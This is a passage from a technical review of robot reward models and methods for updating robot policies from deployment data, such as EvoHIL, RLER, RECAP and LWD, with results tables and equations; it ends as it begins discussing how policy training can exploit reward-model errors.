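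The typical mistakes are easy for a person to spot. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model trained for robotics, gave 5 points to a robot that had failed to open a drawer and 2 points to one that had succeeded. It also gave 5 points on a task to place a toy monkey on a towel, although the gripper was still holding the monkey in the air. When Lee and colleagues had the model describe the failed drawer episode, its description included the fingers closing around the handle, which had not happened.

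Mistakes like these affect what a policy learns. Lee and colleagues trained a physical robot on both tasks with three sources of reward, and tested each resulting policy 20 times:

| Source of reward | Success at moving the monkey | Success at opening the drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward | 50% | 80% |
| A person | 75% | 90% |

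RoboReward scores only whole episodes. *Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) trains a model that scores every video frame, returning a progress value from 0 to 1 and a probability that the task is complete.

In a successful demonstration with $T$ frames, the target for progress at frame $t$ is $t/T$, so it reaches 0.5 halfway through the video. This rule doesn't work for a failure, because the robot may carry a cup almost to a tray and then drop it. For failures, Liang and colleagues give the model two videos with the same instruction, one a success and the other a failure, and train it to pick the success. This lets them train on failures even if nobody has scored the progress in them. Both videos have eight frames, so the model can't use length as a sign of quality.

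Robometer is also trained on altered videos of successful attempts. Some are played partly backwards, so the robot appears to undo its progress. Others are paired with the wrong instruction and given a target of zero throughout, which should help the model recognise when a robot has acted on the wrong object. The full dataset has over a million episodes from 21 kinds of robot. Compared with the best earlier models, Robometer ranked episodes 14% better on average and was 32% better at separating successes from poorer attempts.

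Elapsed time is only a rough measure of progress, since a robot gets credit even while it waits. Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Large Reward Models*, trained a progress model on similar labels with eleven levels. It picked the exact level 13.9% of the time, compared with about 9% for random guessing, and its average error was 0.30 on a scale from 0 to 1. With its weights frozen, the model still improved policies in simulation and on four physical tasks, so even a rough reward can be useful.

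### Why a fixed reward model goes out of date

A reward model's accuracy can vary greatly from one scene to another. The larger RoboReward model had an average error of 0.10 on one set of recordings but 1.39 on another, which showed a two-armed robot handling towels. Its overall average error is therefore a poor guide to how it will perform in a particular workplace, or in the same workplace after the lighting or products change.

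The mix of failures also changes as the policy changes. Liang and colleagues point out that reward models often have to score failures unlike any in their training data, and that such failures are common while a policy is exploring.

*Demonstration-Free Success-Probability Reward Learning for Generalist Robot Policies* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well reward models separate a policy's successes from its failures, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 0 is chance. Robometer scored 0.03 on LIBERO and 0.47 on MetaWorld, another simulated benchmark. After further training on each benchmark, it scored 0.85 and 0.65. The initial LIBERO score is surprisingly low, because Robometer's original training data included LIBERO. Differences in how the two teams prepared the videos may partly explain it.

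Even after the extra training, Robometer tracked lost progress less accurately than gains. During LIBERO demonstrations, its scores rose almost perfectly in order, with a correlation of 0.98. When the researchers played the videos backwards, the correlation with falling progress was only 0.61. In one failed episode, its score stayed high after the robot had begun to lose control of a bowl.

Wu and colleagues' own reward model, eVTA₀, scored 0.98 on LIBERO and 0.94 on MetaWorld. Its 1,600 training episodes on each benchmark came from the same policy as the test episodes, which gave it an advantage over Robometer, whose extra training used demonstrations and deliberately disturbed versions of them. That advantage is also a reason to update a reward model on the current policy's episodes, since those are the ones it has to score. A policy that trains against a fixed reward model for long enough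 may also learn to exploit the model's errors.

### Learning from human confirmations

*EvoHIL* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) updates a success detector while a physical robot learns. An operator watches the robot, takes over when necessary, and confirms when it has completed the task. In earlier systems of this kind, the detector stayed fixed after initial training, even when the operator's confirmations revealed its errors.

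The robot receives a reward of 1, and the episode ends, if the operator confirms success or if the detector's success probability exceeds 0.95 for two frames in a row. Each frame then becomes a training example for the detector, with the label

$$\tilde y_t=h_t^+$$

where $h_t^+$ is 1 if the operator confirmed success at that moment and 0 otherwise. Human confirmations are therefore the only positives. Every other frame is a provisional negative, even if the detector reported success.

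Suppose the detector mistakes a shadow for a cup on the tray and ends the episode. The robot gets a reward it didn't earn, but the image enters the training data as a negative, so the next detector is less likely to make the same mistake. If the detector's own outputs could become positive labels, retraining would reinforce the mistake.

EvoHIL trains each new detector on five negatives for every positive. It varies the cropping and colours of the positive images, and penalises outputs that differ greatly from those of the original detector. It holds out a quarter of the labelled frames for testing. On these frames, the new detector's balanced accuracy, the average of the share of positives it accepts and the share of negatives it rejects, must exceed 0.92. A detector that accepts 99% of positives but rejects only 80% of negatives scores 0.895 and fails. EvoHIL keeps the current detector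 if the test frames contain no positives or no negatives.

A detector that passes still doesn't replace the old one outright. EvoHIL moves the weights in service, $\theta_{\text{dep}}$, a tenth of the way towards the new weights $\theta$:

$$\theta_{\text{dep}}\leftarrow 0.9\,\theta_{\text{dep}}+0.1\,\theta$$

If the new weights stayed the same, it would take seven updates to move more than halfway to them. This protects policy training from sudden changes in the reward, but it also slows good corrections.

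EvoHIL never rewrites the rewards it has stored, so policy training has a stable history to learn from. But an unearned reward stays in the data after the detector improves, until newer episodes displace it. Rescoring old episodes would correct it sooner, but would also change many training targets at once.

### The bias in the confirmations

An operator who doesn't confirm a success may simply have been slow or distracted. Zhang and colleagues describe the effect with the equation

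$$P(C=1\mid o)=q(o)\,P(Y=1\mid o)$$

where $o$ is the image, $Y=1$ means that the task is really complete, $C=1$ means that the operator confirms it, and $q(o)$ is the chance that the operator confirms a real success. The detector learns the probability of a confirmation, which is lower than the probability of success whenever operators miss some successes.

If $q$ is the same everywhere, the detector's scores are too low but still in the right order. Suppose an image of a plastic cup has a 0.9 probability of showing a real success, and an image of a glass cup has a 0.6 probability. If operators confirm half of all successes with either cup, the detector learns 0.45 for plastic and 0.30 for glass. But if operators pay more attention to glass, and confirm 90% of successes with glass cups and 50% with plastic ones, the detector learns 0.54 for glass and 0.45 for plastic, which reverses the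 order.

A good detector can add to the problem. If it detects a success before the operator responds, the episode ends without a confirmation and the successful image becomes a negative example. An operator who came to trust the detector and stopped confirming would gradually train it to reject successes. The test at 0.92 can't prevent this, because the labels on the held-out frames come from the same source.

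Zhang and colleagues accept this bias because they consider false positives more harmful than false negatives. A false positive ends the episode early and rewards the policy for an unfinished task. A false negative usually only delays the robot, which continues until the operator confirms the success or the episode times out.

### How well the updated detector tracked changes

Zhang and colleagues tested the method with a low-cost arm that learned to push candy and stow a medicine box. They changed the scene twice during each training run and measured the detector's balanced accuracy against the operator's confirmations.

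On candy pushing, the updated detector started near 95%, recovered after both changes and finished at about 96%. The fixed original detector fell to about 46%, no better than guessing. On stowing, which was harder, the updated detector fell to about 65% after one change, then recovered to about 91%, while the fixed one fell to about 40%.

Each result comes from a single training run, and the scores measure agreement with the operator's confirmations, not with independent labels of success. The updated detector trained on the same kind of label, so it would score well even if it had copied the operator's omissions. Some of the test frames could also have been in its training data. Each test used frames from all the scenes so far, so the drop after a change looks smaller than it was in the new scene. But the high final scores suggest that the detector still worked on the earlier scenes.

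Task success is more direct evidence. Under changed lighting, the complete system succeeded in 93% of candy-pushing trials, compared with 70% for a version without the updated detector. On stowing, the success rates were 73% and 47%. These results also come from one selected policy per version, but the gaps are large, and the system with the updated detector did better on both tasks.

### Keeping old skills while adapting to new lighting

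EvoHIL adapts the policy to new lighting after the supervised training ends, without running the robot again, and takes two measures against forgetting. It uses an image-generation model to change the lighting in recorded episodes and keeps their actions and rewards. Reusing those actions and rewards is valid only if the generated images leave the objects and the gripper where they were. The method can prepare a policy for a new lamp but not for worn gripper pads, because worn pads change what happens after each action.

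The policy then trains on a mix of 75% original recordings and 25% relit ones. Penalties called anchors keep it close to a frozen copy of itself on examples of expert behaviour, so it can adapt to new images while still producing the actions that worked.

Zhang and colleagues tested the two measures separately on a USB plug insertion task. Before this phase, the best policy succeeded every time under the original lighting but only half the time under the new lighting.

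| Original recordings in the mixture | Anchors | Success, original lighting | Success, new lighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | No | 33% | 57% |
| 0% | Yes | 50% | 67% |
| 75% | No | 77% | 67% |
| 75% | Yes | 100% | 100% |

Training only on relit recordings caused severe forgetting, and anchors alone did not prevent it. This agrees with the earlier evidence for replaying old data. Training with anchors but no relit recordings gave 88% under the new lighting.

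The anchors had two parts. One kept the network's image features close to the frozen copy's. With this part alone, success was 97% under the new lighting but only 57% under the original. The other kept the policy's average actions close to the frozen copy's. With that part alone, success was 80% under the new lighting and 100% under the original.

The perfect scores in the last row of the table are tentative because each row describes one policy from one training run. Without anchors, success under the new lighting varied between 10% and 80% from one saved version to the next, and the researchers did not document a separate set of trials for choosing which version to report. They also used a simpler policy and different anchors from those in the complete system. The broad pattern is plausible, but the exact percentages may not carry over.

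Relighting 8,000 recorded steps from one camera took 6.8 hours on a single graphics card. The tests showed how well the policy adapted to kinds of lighting the researchers had planned for, but not how it would handle unexpected changes.

### Alternating reward and policy updates

EvoHIL has no explicit label for failure. The method of Wu, Wang and colleagues, called RL with Evolving Rewards (RLER), needs one for every episode. Each episode ends with a label of success or failure, and the reward model eVTA₀ learns from these labels to estimate the chance of success at every earlier moment:

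$$r_t=P_\pi(S=1\mid o_0,\ldots,o_t)$$

Here $S=1$ means that the episode succeeds, $o_0,\ldots,o_t$ are the observations so far, and $\pi$ is the policy. The correct score for an image therefore depends on which policy is running. A cup that the gripper holds by its rim might reach the tray 40% of the time under an old policy and 90% under a better one. A fixed model of this kind goes out of date when the policy improves, even if nothing in the room has changed.

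The method needs no human labels for intermediate moments because it relies on the fact that the estimate at each moment must equal the average of the possible estimates one step later, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose the robot has just grasped a cup. There is an 80% chance that the grip holds, which would make the chance of success 0.95, and a 20% chance that the cup slips, which would make it 0.20. The chance of success now is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.80.

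During training, the target for the last moment of an episode is the outcome label. The target for each earlier moment is the estimate that a slowly updated copy of the model gives for one step later, so information about the outcome spreads backwards through the episode.

A simpler method gives every moment its episode's final label. These labels have the same correct answer on average, but a good grasp counts as a failure if the robot later drops the cup, as in SAFE's training. On LIBERO, the simpler method's scores followed the progress of demonstrations much less closely, with a correlation of 0.37 instead of 0.84. But its estimates at the end of an episode were slightly more accurate.

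RLER subtracts 1 from each estimated chance of success before using it as a reward. If it used the estimates directly, a robot could collect more reward by moving slowly, since every extra step would add a positive amount. After the subtraction, a step with a 0.80 chance of success earns a reward of -0.20, and a step with certain success earns 0.

The labels depend on more than recorded outcomes. Wu and colleagues raise the target for a failed episode if it resembles successful ones, so that a robot that ran out of time near the goal gets some credit. Another pretrained model measures the resemblance. This could be risky for the cup robot, because an episode that delivers the wrong cup may look very similar to a success. And if a drifting success detector supplied the outcome labels, eVTA₀ would spread the detector's errors back through every episode.

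In simulation, eVTA₀ was trained beforehand and then fixed, and the success rates of policies trained with it rose by 5.4 to 13.8 percentage points. On the group of long tasks, training with eVTA₀ raised success by 10.8 points, while training with Robometer lowered it by 13.8. Policy training had the same budget of 6,400 episodes for every reward model.

The researchers tested reward updating on two tasks with a physical arm. In one, the arm had to pick a carrot from a moving conveyor and place it on a plate. In the other, it had to place one shuttlecock on another. The researchers ran the starting policy for 50 episodes, trained eVTA₀ on those episodes and used it to improve the policy. They then ran the improved policy for another 50 episodes, updated eVTA₀ and trained the policy again.

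In the comparison version, the same 100 episodes were pooled, eVTA₀ was trained on them once, and then the policy was trained once. Both versions had the same total training budget for the reward model and for the policy.

| Successes in 50 trials | Carrot | Shuttlecock |
|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 32 | 30 |
| Fixed reward, 100 episodes | 36 | 39 |
| RLER, after 50 episodes | 35 | 38 |
| RLER, after 100 episodes | 42 | 43 |

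RLER's success rate was 12 percentage points higher than the fixed reward's on the carrot task and 8 points higher on the shuttlecock task. Most of the advantage came from unfamiliar conditions, where RLER succeeded in 17 of 25 carrot trials, compared with 12 for the fixed reward, and in 16 of 20 shuttlecock trials, compared with 13. With 50 trials per policy, the overall differences of six and four successes could be due to chance.

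The amounts of data and training were equal, so the comparison isolates the effect of the schedule. The fixed reward had trained on episodes from the improved policy, so it was not out of date in the usual sense. A reward model frozen after the first 50 episodes would have been closer to the case where a team deploys a robot and never updates its reward.

RLER also trained the policy in two rounds instead of one, so some of the gain may come from the second round of policy training and not from the updated reward. Training the policy in two rounds with the reward frozen after the first would separate the two effects. With all 100 episodes, the fixed reward succeeded in only one more trial on each task than RLER had after 50. It is encouraging that the extra data helped much more when RLER used it for a second round.

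### Reusing a reward without retraining

A robot may be able to handle new objects without any change to its reward model if it can match them to familiar ones. *GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026) uses a language model to infer these matches from a person's intent.

In GIFT, a language model compares demonstrations that a person prefers with ordinary robot movements in the same scenes, and writes a short description of the difference. If the demonstrations show a robot packing a paintbrush, the description might be "pack art supplies". When a new object appears, the language model checks whether it fits this description. GIFT treats modelling clay as a paintbrush because it fits, but treats a toothbrush as an irrelevant object because it doesn't, despite its similar name and shape.

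The original reward function $R$ then scores the translated episode:

$$\tilde R(\xi'\mid\hat\omega)=R\left(f_{\hat\omega}(\xi')\right)$$

where $\xi'$ is the new episode, $\hat\omega$ is the inferred intent and $f_{\hat\omega}$ replaces each new object with its familiar counterpart. Positions and movements stay the same. A cup robot could handle a new mug in this way by treating it as one of the cups from its training.

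Amin, Dennler and Bobu tested GIFT on four simulated tasks with more than 50 unfamiliar objects, measuring how often the reward ranked a pair of episodes in the same order as a person would. GIFT did 20% better than the next-best method on the two more complex tasks and 7% better on the two simpler ones. The alternatives matched objects by appearance, by name, or with a language model that had no description of the intent. The language model often excluded relevant objects without the description, so the description helped. In a small test with a physical arm, GIFT also gave the highest scores to packing the clay and to storing an iPhone under the intent "store valuables".

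They also proved that if the reward changes smoothly with the similarity between scenes, a close match can cause only a small error in the reward. But the language model judges similarity by the intent it inferred, so the proof gives little protection when that intent is wrong. A description that is too broad, such as "pack useful things", would include the toothbrush.

Unlike EvoHIL and RLER, GIFT needs no new labels and can adapt as soon as a new object arrives. But it can't correct a reward that was wrong from the start, and it relies on accurate descriptions of the objects in the scene. If a slipped camera causes the robot to misidentify a cup, GIFT will translate the wrong object. It also gives an answer even when the intent is unclear, and Amin and colleagues suggest that a future version should estimate its uncertainty and ask the user questions.

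## Updating the policy from deployment data

A reward model, however accurate, only scores what the robot has already done. To change the robot's behavior, engineers must use those scores, and any human corrections, to update the policy's weights. The oldest approach relies mainly on the corrections, and newer methods also use the robot's own successes and failures.

### Giving human corrections more weight

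Behavioural cloning trains a policy to reproduce recorded actions. After a few weeks of deployment, most of the recorded actions are the robot's own, so cloning them all equally mostly teaches the policy to repeat itself, mistakes included. Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues (2023), in *Robot Learning on the Job*, instead gave each action a weight that depends on who chose it and when. Their system, Sirius, trains the policy to maximise

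$$\mathbb{E}\left[w(c)\,\log\pi(a\mid o)\right],\qquad w(c)=\frac{P^*(c)}{P(c)}$$

where $a$ is an action, $o$ is the observation, and $c$ is the action's class. $P(c)$ is the class's share of the data and $P^*(c)$ is the share that the engineers want it to have.

Sirius divides its training data into four classes and weights each one differently. Human interventions get half of the total weight because they show how to escape situations that the policy can't handle. The last 15 robot actions before each takeover get no weight, since the operator took about two seconds to react and the robot was probably already going wrong. Demonstrations keep their original share, and the robot's other actions get the remaining weight.

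Suppose the cup robot's data consists of 10% demonstrations, 10% interventions, 5% actions just before a takeover and 75% other robot actions. An intervention then has a weight of 5, a demonstration 1 and an ordinary robot action 0.53, so an intervention that stops a cup from sliding counts more than nine times as much as an ordinary action.

Liu and colleagues ran three rounds of deployment and retraining on two simulated tasks and two physical ones (inserting gears and packing a coffee pod). Their method, Sirius, beat the best earlier methods by 8% in simulation and 27% on the physical arm, and the operator intervened less in each round. Each physical result comes from one training run and 32 trials.

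Only one operator worked on each task, and the 15-action rule depends on that person's reactions. In the tunnel study described earlier, novices stepped in sooner than experienced operators. If a nervous operator takes over before anything has gone wrong, Sirius discards two seconds of good actions.

Sirius also needs someone to watch the robot constantly. Because the operator rescued every episode, the data contained no failures. Liu and colleagues suggest this is why a reinforcement learning method trained on the same data did poorly at learning which situations were promising.

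### RECAP: telling the policy which actions helped

RECAP, the method that Amin and colleagues used to train π∗0.6, learns from failures too, so many of its episodes can run without an operator ready to take over. A person labels each episode as a success or a failure, and the label sets the reward at every step:

$$r_t=\begin{cases}0 & \text{at the end of a success}\\ -C_{\text{fail}} & \text{at the end of a failure}\\ -1 & \text{at every other step}\end{cases}$$

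The penalty $C_{\text{fail}}$ is large enough to give any failed episode a low total reward. For each recorded moment, the training program totals the rewards from that moment to the end of the episode, and the value function learns to predict the rescaled total. The value function outputs a probability for each of 201 possible totals, and the value is the average of those totals weighted by their probabilities.

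The value function then gives each action an advantage, as in the shirt-folding example at the start. RECAP reduces the advantage to a yes-or-no tag:

$$I_t=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } A(o_t,a_t)>\epsilon_\ell\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where $\epsilon_\ell$ is a threshold for the task $\ell$. During training, the policy's text input includes the words "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative", and the policy learns to reproduce the action that went with them. When the robot goes back to work, the input is always "Advantage: positive". The policy has therefore learned from bad actions without being told to repeat them.

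The training loss has one term without the tag and one with it:

$$-\log\pi(a_t\mid o_t,\ell)-\alpha\log\pi(a_t\mid I_t,o_t,\ell)$$

where $\alpha$ balances the two. In practice, Amin and colleagues leave the tag out of some training examples at random, which serves the same purpose.

Bayes' rule explains why asking for positive actions should help:

$$\pi(a\mid I=1,o)=\pi(a\mid o)\,\frac{P(I=1\mid a,o)}{P(I=1\mid o)}$$

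Suppose the cup robot grasps a cup by the rim 70% of the time and by the body 30% of the time. Rim grasps earn a positive tag 20% of the time and body grasps 80%. Positive rim grasps then make up 14% of all grasps and positive body grasps 24%, so a policy that receives the positive tag should choose the body 63% of the time. The improvement is limited to actions the robot or an operator has already tried. It also depends on the tags, which are self-generated labels even though a person supplied the outcome.

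Operators can still intervene, and RECAP tags all their corrections as positive, whatever the value function predicts. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that people don't always choose the best action and that taking over can disrupt the task. They use corrections to fix large mistakes and rely on the robot's own episodes for the rest.

After each round of data collection, they retrain both networks on all the data collected for the task so far. They start from the original pretrained weights each time because they found this kept the models from drifting over several rounds. A round of training averages about 200 hours on a high-end graphics processor.

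| Task | New episodes per round | Result after two rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Folding T-shirts and shorts | 300 without interventions | Throughput up 50%, success above 90% |
| Assembling boxes | 600 without interventions, 360 with | About 90% success at both folding and labelling the box |
| Folding a T-shirt with the collar up | 600 without interventions | 97% success |

Human annotators judged each test episode against written criteria, such as the quality of the fold. Throughput more than doubled on only two tasks, making espresso and folding mixed laundry. Mixed laundry was also the only task where success stayed below 90%.

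Box assembly throughput fell after the first round and then doubled in the second, so a team that stopped after one round would have ended up with a slower robot.

Amin and colleagues also trained policies on the same laundry data with two older methods. One copies actions with a high advantage and largely ignores the rest. Its policies succeeded reasonably often but worked slowly. The other, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm called PPO, also did much worse than RECAP. Performance also fell when they removed the robot's own episodes and trained only on demonstrations and corrections.

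### Learning while Deploying: updating during the shift

RECAP collects a batch of episodes, stops to retrain and then deploys a new policy. In *Learning while Deploying*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) updated the policy while the robots were working. They trained one policy for eight tasks on 16 two-armed robots. Four were grocery tasks, such as restocking a freezer. The other four took three to five minutes each: brewing tea, making juice, mixing a cocktail and packing shoes.

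The method, LWD, has an offline stage and an online stage. The offline stage uses 652.5 hours of stored data, of which 337 are demonstrations, 128 are episodes from older policies, and 188 are recordings of people deliberately exploring ways to fail. In the online stage, 16 robots work for four hours, or about 60 robot-hours in total, and send every episode to a shared buffer. Each training batch is half old data and half new. Every 50 training steps, the central computer sends the updated policy to all the robots.

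The reward is 1 at the end of a success and 0 at all other times, which gives little guidance during a five-minute task. *Learning while Deploying* (LWD, 2026), the robot maker AGIBOT's account of the project, points out that a failure late in tea-making may come from a poor grasp much earlier. LWD therefore trains a critic, $Q(s,a)$, to estimate the future reward after taking action chunk $a$ in situation $s$, which includes the instruction. The critic discounts future reward slightly for each step of delay, so a success four minutes away is worth about half as much as an immediate one.

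A second network, $V(s)$, predicts how the critic's scores are distributed over the actions that the data contains for situations like $s$. The critic's training target is

$$y=r_t+\gamma^{H}\,\text{Quant}_\tau\left(V(s_{t+H})\right)$$

where $r_t$ is the reward during the chunk, $\gamma=0.9999$ is the discount, and $H=30$ is the length of a chunk, or one second of movement. $\text{Quant}_\tau$ is the score that a share $\tau$ of the actions don't exceed.

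Suppose the data contains five ways of gripping a teapot, with scores of 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.8 and 0.9. The average is 0.48, but with $\tau=0.8$ the target uses 0.8. This trains the critic as if the robot will choose one of the better grips from now on, without estimating scores for grips that nobody has tried. LWD lowers $\tau$ when the scores are widely spread, because the high ones are more likely to be errors.

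Wang and colleagues compared this method with a standard one that learns a single value for each situation. After online training, the new method scored 91% on the long tasks and the standard one 78%.

The other difficulty is using the critic to change the policy. The policy, based on π0.5, is a flow-based VLA. It turns random noise into an action chunk over several small steps, and a network $f$ determines the direction of each step. The critic can show which change to the finished chunk would raise its score, but tracing that change back through all the steps is slow and unstable.

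LWD uses a method called Q-learning with adjoint matching. It aims for a policy of the form

$$\pi^*(a\mid s)\propto\pi_\beta(a\mid s)\,\exp\left(\frac{Q(s,a)}{\lambda}\right)$$

where $\pi_\beta$ is a frozen policy trained on demonstrations and $\lambda$ controls how much the critic counts. With $\lambda=0.2$, for instance, an action that scores 0.9 becomes 7.4 times as likely relative to one that scores 0.5. An action that the demonstration policy would almost never choose stays unlikely unless its score is far higher.

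To approach this policy, LWD runs the frozen network from noise to a finished chunk and computes the critic's gradient there. It then works backwards to get a correction signal $g_w$ for each stage $w$ of the process. The new network $f_\theta$ minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\int_0^1\left\lVert\frac{2(f_\theta-f_\beta)}{\sigma_w}+\sigma_w g_w\right\rVert^2 dw$$

where $f_\beta$ is the frozen network and $\sigma_w$ sets the size of the correction at each stage. The loss is zero when $f_\theta=f_\beta-\tfrac{1}{2}\sigma_w^2 g_w$. Since $g_w$ starts out as the negative of the critic's gradient, each step of the new policy is the old step plus a small push towards a higher score. This makes training an ordinary regression problem at each stage.

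| Method | Grocery jobs | Long tasks | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating demonstrations | 84% | 68% | 76% |
| Imitation with human interventions | 96% | 73% | 85% |
| RECAP | 95% | 77% | 85% |
| LWD, offline stage only | 97% | 79% | 88% |
| LWD, both stages | 99% | 91% | 95% |

The offline stage raised the average by 12 points and the online stage added another 7. Nearly all of the gain on grocery jobs came from the offline stage. On the long tasks, the two stages contributed about equally.

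The 95% average includes partial credit, so it is not a success rate. The grocery jobs are strictly pass or fail, but on the long tasks trained human raters scored each part as 1, 0.5 or 0. If a robot completes seven of eight parts of the tea task and then fails to serve the tea, it scores 87.5%. Wang and colleagues don't give the number of test episodes, so it is hard to judge how much chance contributed to the smaller differences.

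The comparison with RECAP also does not separate the effect of the method from the effect of the data. RECAP got about 120 hours of new episodes, twice as many as LWD, but not the 188 hours of deliberate failures. The researchers did not test a version of LWD that kept training on old data for the same four hours, which would have shown how much of the 7 points came from the new episodes.

### Collective Experience Learning: 96 robots and no critic

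Yu, Yu and colleagues (2026) returned to imitation in *Learning from Fleet Experience*. Their method, Collective Experience Learning, trains the first policy on human demonstrations and interventions. After that, the policy learns only from actions the robots chose themselves. Operators label each episode as a success or failure and reset the scene.

The policy learns by copying actions from successful episodes, and it practises most on those that resemble the lead-up to a failure. When an episode fails, the system takes a clip of up to three seconds that stops a third of a second before the end of the episode. It then searches the fleet's successful episodes for moments with similar images and joint positions. A match must keep the frames in order but can be up to twice as long as the clip. The system selects the ten closest matches and extends each by a second at both ends. If a robot at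 one table topples a box lid, for example, the policy practises how robots at other tables placed theirs.

Each successful action chunk $i$ has a priority, which changes after every search:

$$w_i\leftarrow 0.88\,w_i+\frac{\text{frames of chunk } i \text{ inside a match}}{30}$$

The training program samples chunks in proportion to their priorities. A new chunk starts at 0.5. If the next search matches all 30 of its frames, its priority rises to 1.44, while an unmatched chunk falls to 0.44. The matched chunk is then more than three times as likely as the unmatched one to appear in training. If every search matched all its frames, its priority would approach 8.3.

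Yu and colleagues explain the benefit with a simplified model in which a task has independent stages. In this model, an extra training example for one stage raises overall success in proportion to the square of that stage's failure rate. An extra example for a stage that fails 20% of the time therefore raises success four times as much as one for a stage that fails 10% of the time.

Every policy was tested on two robots that had contributed no training data, with 60 trials on each. Written rules defined success, and on most tasks standing idle for more than eight seconds counted as failure.

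| Task | Robots in training | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arranging flowers | 16 | 98.3% | 99.2% |
| Folding clothes | 16 | 85.8% | 98.3% |
| Charging a phone | 16 | 60.0% | 97.5% |
| Assembling a stool | 32 | 81.7% | 93.3% |
| Packing a phone | 96 | 79.2% | 98.3% |

Searching for matching moments greatly improved the results. With 16 robots on the phone-packing task, the full method reached 86.7%, while sampling all successes equally gave 64.2%, well below the starting policy. Copying the fleet's successes can therefore make the policy worse.

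Training with small fleets also lowered phone-packing success, to 50.8% with four robots and 70.8% with eight. Each robot worked for the same length of time, so larger fleets also collected more episodes. The results don't distinguish the benefit of more robots from the benefit of more data.

The researchers also ran one round of RECAP, after which phone-packing success fell slightly, from 79.2% to 75.0%. That round used only 458 new episodes and 978 older ones, while the 96 robots collected 9,834 episodes in a day. The drop is weak evidence against RECAP, especially since box assembly in the original RECAP work also got worse on one measure before it improved.

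### Data, updates and human work

| | RECAP | LWD | Collective Experience Learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| New data | 300 to 960 episodes per round | About 60 robot-hours | 9,834 episodes in the largest run |
| Use of success labels | Train a value function | Train a critic | Select episodes to copy |
| New policy | After each round | Every 50 training steps | Every 500 training steps |
| Human work after the first policy | Labels, resets, optional interventions | Interventions when needed | Labels, resets, safety monitoring |

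Updating a policy too often can make it worse. On phone packing with 16 robots, Yu and colleagues got 86.7% with a new policy every 500 steps, 80.0% with one every 1,500 steps and 75.0% with one every 100. They suggest that very frequent updates leave too little experience from each version. LWD did well with an update every 50 steps, but its batches and training method differ, so the best interval probably has to be found for each system.

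Collective Experience Learning doesn't require people to steer robots through difficult corrections, which is the most skilled work. It still needs many people, because the 96 robots finished 24 episodes a minute and each episode required a label and a reset. A company might want to automate the labelling with a success detector, but the policy would then copy any failure that the detector labelled a success.

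### How one site's error reaches every robot

When robots at several sites share a policy, bad data from one site can affect all of them. Suppose ten sites each run 200 cup-placing episodes a day. At nine sites, the robots succeed 90% of the time and the labels are correct, so each site contributes 180 successes. At the tenth, the robot delivers the wrong cup in 40 episodes, and a new employee labels any cup on the tray a success. That site contributes 200 "successes", more than any other, and 40 of them are wrong-object failures. The updated policy could then start to deliver wrong cups at all ten sites.

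Those 40 episodes are only 2% of the accepted data, but a method can give them far more influence. In Collective Experience Learning, the search compares images and joint positions but not instructions. This was harmless in the published tests because each task had a single instruction. In the cup fleet, a correctly labelled wrong-cup failure at another site might match the tenth site's false successes more closely than it matches any real success, and training would then reinforce the error. In RECAP and LWD, the false labels would instead raise the estimated value of reaching for the wrong cup.

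Correct labels don't remove the problem entirely. If one robot learns to squeeze harder because its pads are worn, robots with new pads may copy it.

Pooling data across sites can also protect a fleet from one site's peculiarities, because good data from the other sites dilutes them. When Yu and colleagues trained the phone-charging policy on human interventions from one robot, success on the two test robots fell from 15.8% to 0.8%. With interventions from four robots, it rose to 59.2%. They suspect the first policy had adapted to one robot's surroundings and one operator's habits. Pooling doesn't correct for a faulty success detector that every site uses.

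All 96 robots worked at a single site, so the study can't show what happens when workplaces differ. Even at that site, two robots succeeded in most of their episodes while two others failed in most of theirs.

In an eight-hour LWD run, a new policy typically reached the robots 38 seconds after its release. The published procedure includes no test of each policy before release, so a bad update could be running on all 16 robots within about a minute. Such a test would delay each update but limit the damage from a bad one.

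### Improvement under steady conditions

None of these four studies deliberately introduced drift, such as a worn gripper or a camera that moved partway through, and measured whether updating restored the success rate. Amin and colleagues tested each policy in the setting where they had collected its data. Wang and colleagues varied the objects, shelf layouts and instructions, and Yu and colleagues tested on different robots of the same model, but conditions did not get worse over time in either study. RECAP's collar experiment came closest to testing a repair, because it started each episode with the shirt in a position that often made the old policy fail. EvoHIL changed the scene during training, but only with one arm and short tasks.

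The results show that deployment data can improve an imperfect policy while the job stays roughly the same. Recovering from drift could be harder because old successes may no longer be good examples. If the cup robot's pads wear smooth, the gentle grip that succeeded in thousands of stored episodes would now drop the cup.

The methods would discard those episodes at very different speeds. RECAP retrains on everything collected for the task, and LWD draws half of every batch in its online stage from the offline data. Collective Experience Learning keeps a moving window of recent successes, which would cover roughly two hours of work for the 96 robots. A short window lets the policy adapt to changes faster but loses rare situations sooner, and the earlier evidence on forgetting supports keeping old data.

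Liu and colleagues compared ways to delete data when storage is limited. Deleting the episodes with the fewest interventions first let them keep only 500 of more than 3,000 episodes from a simulated task without losing performance. Deleting the oldest first worked less well. But conditions in that test were constant, and after a gripper has worn down, the oldest episodes may be the most misleading.

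## How policy training amplifies errors in the reward

Training pushes a policy towards whatever its reward model scores highly. If some failures also score highly, training can make them more common, which researchers call reward exploitation or reward hacking. Engineers usually check for this by confirming that the reward model scores successes above failures and that the success rate rises during training. Both can be true while the robot also learns a high-scoring failure, such as delivering the wrong cup.

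### How training reweights episodes

Many training methods limit how far a policy can move from its starting point. They look for the policy $\pi$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

where $r$ is the reward for an episode and $\pi_0$ is the starting policy. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, measures how differently the two policies behave, and $\beta$ sets the penalty for that difference. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) gives the solution:

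$$\pi(\tau)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(\tau)\,\exp\left(\frac{r(\tau)}{\beta}\right)$$

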